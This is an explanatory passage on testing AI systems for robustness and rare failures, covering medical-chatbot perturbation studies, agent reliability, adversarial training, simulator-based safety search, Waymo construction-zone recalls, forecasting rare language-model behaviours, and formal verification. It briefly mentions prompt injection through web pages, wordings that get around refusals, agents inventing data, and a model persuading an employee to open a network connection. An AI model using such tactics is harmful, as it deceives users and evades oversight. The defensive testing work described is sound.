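Some of this apparent fragility comes from the tests. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 wordings of the instructions and found that rigid scoring caused much of the variation in results. For example, a scoring program that accepts only "B" may reject the correct answer "the second option". The results varied much less when another language model judged the meaning of the answers. Testers should therefore read some of the failed answers before concluding that the model is fragile.

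### Patients who write differently

Rigid scoring is a less likely explanation when a model stops advising a patient to see a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine changes to patients' messages. They swapped or removed signs of the patient's gender, made the tone more hesitant or more colorful, and added typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks and unusual capitalization. None of these changes should have affected the medical advice. Four models then answered the messages, and the researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic or get further care, such as a laboratory test.

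Language models can give different answers to identical messages, so the researchers also repeated the original messages and subtracted this variation. On average, altering the messages changed the advice about managing at home about 7 percentage points more often than repeating them did. Changes toward self-care rose by about 5 points, and changes that were wrong according to clinicians' answers rose by about 4. Colorful language, with words like "wow" and "really", had the largest effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the shift toward less care.

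MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-care advice, but in the study that range refers to changed answers of any kind. The models tested included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all old by 2026 standards, so current models may behave differently. The study also used a language model to sort the answers. The method is still a good one for hospitals to copy, particularly the comparison with repeated messages and the separate count of the more dangerous errors.

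*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 medical students who judged similar cases. Changes in gender and tone affected the models' decisions more than the students'. But the students were more affected when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary, and they recommended less care. The researchers note that these formats may hide clinical information or make it less prominent. If so, the alteration was less harmless than it seemed, and the students may have been right to change their answers.

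### Succeeding every time

A model that succeeds on 95 percent of attempts sounds reliable. But if a job requires ten successes in a row and the attempts are independent, it will finish the job only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

of the time, or about 60 percent. To finish 95 percent of such jobs, it would have to succeed on about 99.5 percent of individual attempts.

In practice, a model's attempts are often not independent. One model might fail at random on 5 percent of attempts, while another always fails on the same 5 percent of questions and never on the rest. Both have the same average failure rate, but if a user asks one question ten times, the second model will answer correctly all ten times in 95 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent for the first.

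Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of failure. They wrote 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants, such as asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model answered a question correctly $c$ times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked from those six were all correct is

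$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

One mistake in six attempts reduces this chance to $5/15$, or one in three. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 attempts had to be right. The last column below shows the expected result if a model's attempts were independent and had the same chance of success on every question.

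| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than they would have if their failures had been independent, because the failures clustered on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

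Failures clustered much less within a group of variants. A model that failed one version usually solved the other three every time, so its result on a single wording is weak evidence of how it will do on the others. It is also hard to guess which wording will make models fail. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though reviewers had found it as clear as the rest.

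Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so these figures don't measure everyday failure rates. They also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. Individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, but nobody tested whether they would succeed 16 times out of 16.

The study also traced 73 percent of the wrong answers to misperceived images, and more reasoning did little to help with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-attempt score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. A developer could fix much of the mathematical and rule-following error by letting the model reason for longer, but would need to improve its vision to fix the visual errors.

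In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had changed. In these cases, the model responded too little to changes in its input. A model that ignored its input would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, so testers also need to include changes that should alter the answer.

### Agents with faulty tools

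An agent's input includes whatever its tools return, and testers can alter that too. They can make a database time out, return a garbled reply or rename the fields in its records. A good agent might try again or find the information elsewhere.

Missing data requires more care, because the right action may change. If an agent handling a refund cannot retrieve the order, it should say so and stop. A test that records only whether the agent finished the task would give the same score to an agent that reports the problem and stops as to one that invents an order number, although inventing the number is much worse.

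In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, coped with altered inputs and conditions. The agents did general research tasks and handled airline customer service requests. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing. They measured robustness as accuracy under the altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80 to 72 percent would score 0.9.

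Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Many had more trouble with reworded instructions, which is surprising because a person would probably find a broken database more disruptive than a paraphrase.

Repeated runs gave the least encouraging results. An agent that succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs at a task has a consistency score of $(2p - 1)^2$ on that task. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and four out of five give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, because the agent is predictable, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

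The study covered just two sets of tasks, with one supporting program for each, and newer models may have improved. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, an agent could solve a task correctly but appear overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on who checks the work. A programmer can use a coding assistant that succeeds nine times out of ten, because the programmer reviews its code. The same success rate could be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review.

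### Noise and adversaries

All the changes so far arise by accident or resemble ones that do. An adversary instead looks for a change that makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and its right answer $y$, average-case robustness is the chance of a right answer after a randomly chosen corruption $c$:

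$$P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big).$$

Worst-case robustness is the chance that the answer stays right under every change $\delta$ smaller than some limit $b$:

$$P\big(f(x + \delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\| < b\big).$$

If one in 10,000 tiny alterations to a photograph would fool a classifier, a tester who tries 100 at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. An attacker can instead use the model's responses to work toward an alteration that succeeds. A classifier that is highly accurate on foggy photographs could therefore still be easy to fool deliberately.

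An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or document that a language model agent will read, or search for wording that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

Testing against adversaries is also less conclusive. A tester can estimate how much fog reduces a model's accuracy on average by using enough photographs, but a failed attack shows only that that attack did not work. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often quickly defeated new defenses.

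### Training on altered inputs

The obvious fix is to train the model on the kinds of input it handles badly. In data augmentation, developers add altered copies of their training examples and keep the correct answers unchanged. For example, they might add a blurred copy of a dog photograph that is still labelled "dog".

Training on altered images works well for the alterations in the training data. Li and colleagues trained one model on their six distortions to check that the altered images still held enough information to identify the objects. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on images covered with stickers. On undistorted images, it fell only from 99.8 to 99.2 percent.

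But the improvement may not extend to anything else. Li and colleagues suspect that their model learned tricks specific to these distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich report earlier findings that training on one kind of blur was not enough to handle other kinds, and that training on several could slightly reduce performance. Later work found that some methods improved ImageNet-C scores only because their training alterations resembled those in the test. The last step of the procedure therefore calls for new kinds of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on their 15 corruptions and wanted anyone who did so to disclose it.

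Adversarial training applies the same idea to attacks. At each step, the developer's program searches for a small change that makes the model's error as large as possible, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| < b} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the answer is. The search makes training much slower, and the model may also lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a well-known 2018 experiment on small photographs, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT compared two versions of a classifier. The normally trained one got 95.2 percent of ordinary photographs right, but only 3.5 percent under a strong attack. Adversarial training raised the second figure to 45.8 percent and lowered the first to 87.3. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, and even the hardened classifier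 failed more than half the time under attack.

Protection against attacks does not guarantee protection against ordinary damage either. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which a model with a hardened image component described a photograph at increasing levels of blur. At the lowest level it reported a table with a vase of flowers, and at the highest a window with a person's reflection. One photograph cannot show how common such failures are. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that one defense made a classifier's answers much steadier under small everyday changes to a picture, even though attackers had already learned to bypass it.

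## Searching for rare failures and proving their absence

Tests with noisy inputs work well for finding faults that appear in a few percent of cases. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses will probably not show up among a few thousand test inputs, but it could occur every day in a popular product. Developers can run many more tests, search for the fault deliberately, or try to prove mathematically that it cannot occur.

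### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of its uses, and testers try it on $n$ cases drawn at random from those uses. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

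When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When a system passes $n$ tests without a failure, statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound of about $3/n$ on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such test series would have turned up a failure. A rate of 300 failures per million uses is therefore compatible with 10,000 clean tests. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million questions a day would fail 30,000 times a day. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 470 per million.

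The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

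In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) did a similar calculation for New York taxis, which had one crash involving death or serious injury per 134 million miles. A test fleet that drove 122.8 million miles without such a crash would give only 60 percent confidence that its crash rate was as low as the taxis'. Reaching 95 percent would take about 400 million miles. They called even these distances optimistic, because the calculation assumes that failures are random and independent and that the testing resembles real driving.

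The RAND argument also assumes that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the argument but noted that it requires "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A developer that updates its software every few weeks cannot simply add up the miles from all the versions, since an update may introduce a new fault. For a language model, changes in how people use it may be the bigger problem. Ten thousand answers to ordinary questions without a failure are weak evidence of how often the model will fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

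### Searching in a simulator

Most random tests cover situations the system handles easily. Guided search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that do this without requiring knowledge of the system's inner workings. Testers may want to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate how often failures happen. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers a wide range of such methods in a common framework.

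Aircraft collision avoidance is a standard example, which JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, used to demonstrate the book's methods. Suppose two aircraft are flying toward each other and a program tells one pilot to climb or descend. A guided search for failures could go like this:

1. Build a simulator and list what can vary in it, such as errors in the measured altitude, the pilot's reaction time and the wind. Engineers call these variations disturbances.
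2. Define a failure, and choose a measure of how close each run came to it. Here a failure could be passing within 100 meters, and the measure could be the smallest distance between the aircraft.
3. Run the simulator with some set of disturbances and record the measure.
4. Have an optimizer, a program that looks for the lowest value of a measure, propose new disturbances based on the runs that came closest to failing.
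5. Repeat until a run fails or the time runs out.

The invented results below show why the measure is useful.

| Run | Disturbances | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 900 m |
| 2 | Altitude reading slightly wrong | 750 m |
| 3 | Pilot reacts 5 seconds late | 600 m |
| 4 | Wrong reading and late reaction | 240 m |
| 5 | Wrong reading, late reaction and a downdraft | 60 m |

A tester who recorded only passes and failures would see four identical passes and have no reason to try the fifth combination. The distances show that the two small errors are much more dangerous together than separately.

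Safety rules can be more complicated than a minimum distance. A rule might require an aircraft to start climbing within five seconds of an instruction and keep climbing until it is clear. Engineers can write such rules in a formal language and calculate how close a whole simulated flight came to breaking them, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in an introduction to these methods.

A poor measure can misdirect the search. A car passes close to parked vehicles on almost every trip, so an optimizer that minimizes the distance to any object might spend all its time on safe parking maneuvers. An optimizer can also keep refining one near miss while a different kind of failure goes undetected. When a guided search finds no failures, testers cannot apply the rule of three, because the optimizer did not choose the runs at random.

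### The likeliest way to fail

An optimizer that only has to cause a collision may produce a scenario in which a pilot deliberately flies into the other aircraft, which teaches engineers little. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable series of disturbances that ends in failure. A thesis by Moss credits Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center with originally developing the method.

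If the disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are independent, the probability of the whole series is the product of their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t).$$

This makes the problem suitable for reinforcement learning. A learning program controls the disturbances and loses points at each step, with more lost for less probable disturbances. It loses many more points if the run ends without a failure, and this penalty grows with how far the run was from failing. The program therefore learns to cause failures with disturbances that could plausibly happen.

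Suppose one collision requires the pilot to do the opposite of what the program advises, which happens once in a million flights. Another requires three slightly wrong altitude readings in a row, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The second collision has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so it is 125 times as likely, though none of the wrong readings looks alarming.

With an ordinary optimizer, testers can get a similar effect by changing what it minimizes. The Stanford AI Lab gives the formula

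$$c'(X) = c(X) - \lambda\, p(X),$$

where $c(X)$ is low when the series of disturbances $X$ comes close to causing a failure, $p(X)$ is the probability of that series, and $\lambda$ sets how much probability should count.

Engineers can start with the most likely failure, but it can account for only a small part of the total risk. A thousand different series of events, each with a probability of one in a million, would have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, eight times that of the collision caused by wrong readings.

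### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Importance sampling estimates the total. Testers make dangerous conditions much more common in the simulator than they are in reality, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. After $N$ runs, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

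where $\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a self-driving car meets a stalled truck in dense fog on one trip in 10,000, and testers include this situation in half of their simulated trips. Each failure in the fog then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. If 40 of 1,000 simulated trips fail, all of them in the fog, the estimate is

$$\frac{40 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.000008,$$

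or 8 failures per million trips. With ordinary random testing, the testers would have needed about 125,000 trips on average to see even one.

This estimate is good for trips in fog but very poor for all others. The other 500 simulated trips were ordinary, with a weight of about 2 each, so a single failure among them would have added 2,000 failures per million to the estimate. By the rule of three, 500 trips without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 0.6 percent on ordinary trips. Importance sampling saves a lot of work if testers already know roughly where the danger is, so they often combine it with a guided search.

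Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues combined learning and importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They trained the surrounding traffic in a simulation to challenge an automated car. Dangerous moments are so rare that a learning program would normally spend nearly all its training on uneventful driving, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, where it responded to virtual traffic. Their method estimated the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

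At the upper end, 275 million miles would shrink to 2,750. But the weights are only as accurate as the testers' estimates of how often real drivers brake suddenly or cut in. If real traffic does something that the simulated traffic never does, speeding up the test will not reveal the resulting failure.

### A closed lane on the freeway

Edge cases are rare or extreme situations that ordinary testing is unlikely to include. Many are unusual combinations of familiar things. For example, a self-driving car has encountered cones, signs, trucks and people separately many times, but a freeway lane closed for night work combines them.

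On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

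NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 cars in June, and began returning them to freeways on June 25. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one.

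The cars entered closed lanes again less than five months later. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

The incidents also show why independence is a strong assumption. Cars that run the same software can all misread the same row of cones, so seven can fail in one day after millions of uneventful miles. A fleet's mileage then overstates how many different situations it has tested.

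Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

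These figures are compatible with the freeway ban. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeway crash rates because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. Entering a construction zone without hitting anything also doesn't count as a crash, even if it endangers workers.

Waymo's total is also close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. The company still does not report a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for that result to be statistically significant. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatalities over that distance, so even zero deaths would barely be enough to show a difference.

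### Forecasting what a language model will rarely do

Testers of language models have an advantage over testers of cars because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times. If they can see the probability the model gives to each token, they can also calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it. They may find that one question is much more likely than another to get a harmful answer, even though the model answered both safely in testing.

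Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict what a model would do across many more queries than they had tested. They estimated the probability $p$ that each test query would produce an unwanted behavior, and looked at how the highest probabilities were distributed. They converted each one to a score,

$$s = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as the behavior becomes more likely. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line. Testers can fit that line and extend it to queries they have not seen.

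The invented numbers below show how this could work for a test of 1,000 queries.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Chance of the behavior per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion | Measured on 100 queries |
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 5 in a million | Measured on 10 queries |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 | Measured on 1 query |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1 in 90 | Forecast |
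| 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 7 in 100 | Forecast |

A developer that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no bad answers. But the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold drop in the share of queries that reach it. Among 100,000 user queries, the developer should expect about one that produces the behavior 7 percent of the time.

The real forecasts were useful but rough. In one experiment on misuse, Jones and colleagues predicted how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Their average error was 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a simpler method that assumed the probabilities followed a log-normal curve. An error of 1.67 means a forecast is wrong by a factor of about five if the scale uses natural logarithms, and by more if it uses base 10. For forecasts about 10,000 queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced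 the error from 2.15 to 1.29.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses estimates for individual queries to predict the worst case among unseen ones. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds that level is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Suppose only one query in 10,000 has a risk above 1 percent. The chance that 10,000 queries from users will include at least one of these is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63 percent. $F$ is hard to estimate near its upper end, where testers have little data, so the paper uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods.

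Researchers have also begun to borrow more directly from engineering. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites recent work on importance sampling from structural and reliability engineering, where engineers want to estimate how often a structure will fail without waiting for failures to happen.

All these forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same population as the test queries. That may be reasonable for a tutoring service whose students ask similar questions every year. It is much less reasonable after a new way of getting around a model's refusals spreads online, because thousands of people may then send a type of query that was absent from the test. Automated auditors search for such queries and can find some of them, but they do not measure how common those queries will be.

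### Proving that a network cannot fail

The hospital in the earlier triage example wanted its model to recommend waiting only if it would do so for every set of measurements within the expected error. Testers can't try every set because there are infinitely many. But a trained network is a mathematical function with known weights, so testers can sometimes prove what it will do across a whole range of inputs. Such a proof is a kind of formal verification.

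A tiny network is enough to show how. It takes two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on some standard scale, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

The model recommends waiting if $y$ is above 0.5. A patient's measurements are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so $y = 3 - 1 = 2$ and the model recommends waiting. Each measurement could be wrong by up to 0.5. The simplest way to check all possible values is to work out the lowest and highest value at each step.

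| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 4 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $y = h_1 - h_2$ | 0 | 4 |

The true output must lie between 0 and 4. Since that range includes values below 0.5, the calculation has neither proved the recommendation safe nor found an error. For $y$ to be 0, $h_1$ would have to be at its lowest, which requires $x_1 = 1.5$, while $h_2$ is at its highest, which requires $x_1 = 2.5$, and no patient can have both values.

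A better method keeps track of how the quantities depend on each other. Neither sum can be negative here, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2.$$

The output therefore lies between 1 and 3, which is above 0.5. This proves that no measurement error of the expected size can change the advice for this patient. The hospital would need a new calculation for the next patient, or one that covers a wider range of inputs.

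Larger networks are harder to verify because many of their units could be either zero or positive within the permitted range. A verifier can split the problem into two cases for each such unit, but 30 units give more than a billion combinations. Practical tools calculate bounds for whole groups of cases and split only the groups they cannot settle.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. α,β-CROWN, one of today's leading verifiers, can handle image networks with millions of parameters, at least when the permitted changes to the image are small. The largest language models in 2026 are many thousands of times bigger. A second obstacle is that a verifier needs a precise definition of failure. Developers can define "the advice changes from waiting to urgent" exactly, but they can't do the same for "the answer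 helps someone build a weapon".

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives up some certainty so that it can work on larger networks. A program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established the method's standard guarantee in a 2019 paper.

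Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, with $p_A$ above one half. Then no change to the photograph smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image. A small change to the photograph can shift the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

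Suppose the network labels all 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph "dog". By the rule of three, the probability of that label is at least 0.9997 with 95 percent confidence. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 3.43 \approx 1.7$. If the lower bound were 0.9, the radius would be 0.64. The guarantee is mathematical, but $p_A$ is estimated by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

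The method works with any classifier, including ones far too large for exact verification. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49 percent of photographs against every change smaller than 0.5. No number of failed attacks can provide such a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only very small changes. Spread evenly over a typical color image used by these networks, a change of 0.5 amounts to about a third of one brightness step out of 255. The guarantee also does not cover a rotated photograph or a dog in an unusual place. For text, even defining a small change is hard, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

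### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover what an AI system does in the world as well as how its network responds to an input. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
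- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

For a machine that makes DNA, the world model would have to predict what a given sequence could do, and the specification would set a limit on the risk of harm. Before the machine made the sequence, the verifier would have to prove that the risk stayed below that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues compare such requirements with the high standards for critical infrastructure. They think developers should have to demonstrate that systems above some level of risk or capability are safe. They also argue that systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive with those without them.

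Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harm happens in a physical world that people can describe only approximately. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

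The loss of the Mars Polar Lander strengthens the objection. The lander's software requirements were incomplete, so a proof that the software met them would not have saved it.

Dickson thinks the problem is much worse for the dangers that worry AI researchers most. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require modeling its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need detailed data about its starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a finished proof, the owner of a DNA machine would have to confirm that the physical machine, including its circuits, matched the one in the proof.

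An inexact model can still be useful if engineers know how uncertain it is. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to $\delta$ as long as the world model is right, and the model has a probability $m$ of being wrong in some important way. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + m.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and $m$ is one in a hundred, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the model. A stricter proof would barely reduce that risk, but testing the model against reality could reduce it a great deal.

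A critical comment on Dickson's essay argues that he attacked an unnecessarily ambitious version of the idea. Advocates have also proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. This is a good but limited reply. Checking a sequence against a list does not require simulating the human body, but someone still has to write the list, and a proof about listed pathogens offers no protection against one that nobody thought to include.

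Researchers could also replace part of a trained network with something easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as ordinary program code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker, an advocate of this approach, calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and a short correct program, and it is unclear how many of a language model's abilities have either.

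*Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace work on the safety of general AI systems. The speaker expects developers who use only verified tools to lose out to those who build more capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that safe systems could stay competitive. This is one of the main points in dispute, and neither side yet has a large verified system to use as evidence.

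### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer checked step by step. This makes one part of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal much more plausible. Proofs about software used to require so much expert labor that developers reserved them for small and critical programs. If AI can write these proofs and a simple, trusted program can check them, developers can use them far more widely without trusting the AI.

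Dickson had already expected AI to help prove theorems. He thought building the models and specifications was the harder work, and mathematical proofs do not remove that difficulty. A famous conjecture often fits in a few lines, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a chatbot not to mislead people. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to decide whether the definitions describe what they care about.

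The benefits may therefore come first in the ordinary software around a model. A developer could ask an AI system to prove that a program running in a restricted test environment cannot connect to the internet. That property can be stated precisely, and the relevant code is much smaller than a language model. The proof would not cover hardware faults or an employee whom the model persuades to open a connection, so the developer would still need other safeguards.

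## Explaining a model's decisions to find its errors

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Hans became famous for seeming to understand questions and answer them correctly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to small changes in the questioner's expression and failed when he could not see a human face. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

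A model learns whatever predicts the right answer in its training data. This can include spurious correlations, patterns that work in that data for the wrong reason and fail elsewhere. Developers usually test a model on data from the same source, where the same patterns hold, so a model that relies on them still scores well. An explanation can reveal this fault even when the answer is correct, for example by showing that a model recognized a horse by the caption under the photograph.

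Many explanation methods are "post hoc", meaning developers apply them to a finished model they can't read directly. LIME and Shapley values are two of the best known.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one decision at a time. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
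2. Make many copies with randomly chosen parts removed. In an image, this means turning patches gray.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the results and show the parts that matter most in it.

Let $f(z)$ be the original model's output for an altered copy $z$, and let $z'$ be a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy still contains. The simple model $g$ adds up a score for each part present. LIME chooses the scores that minimize

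$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

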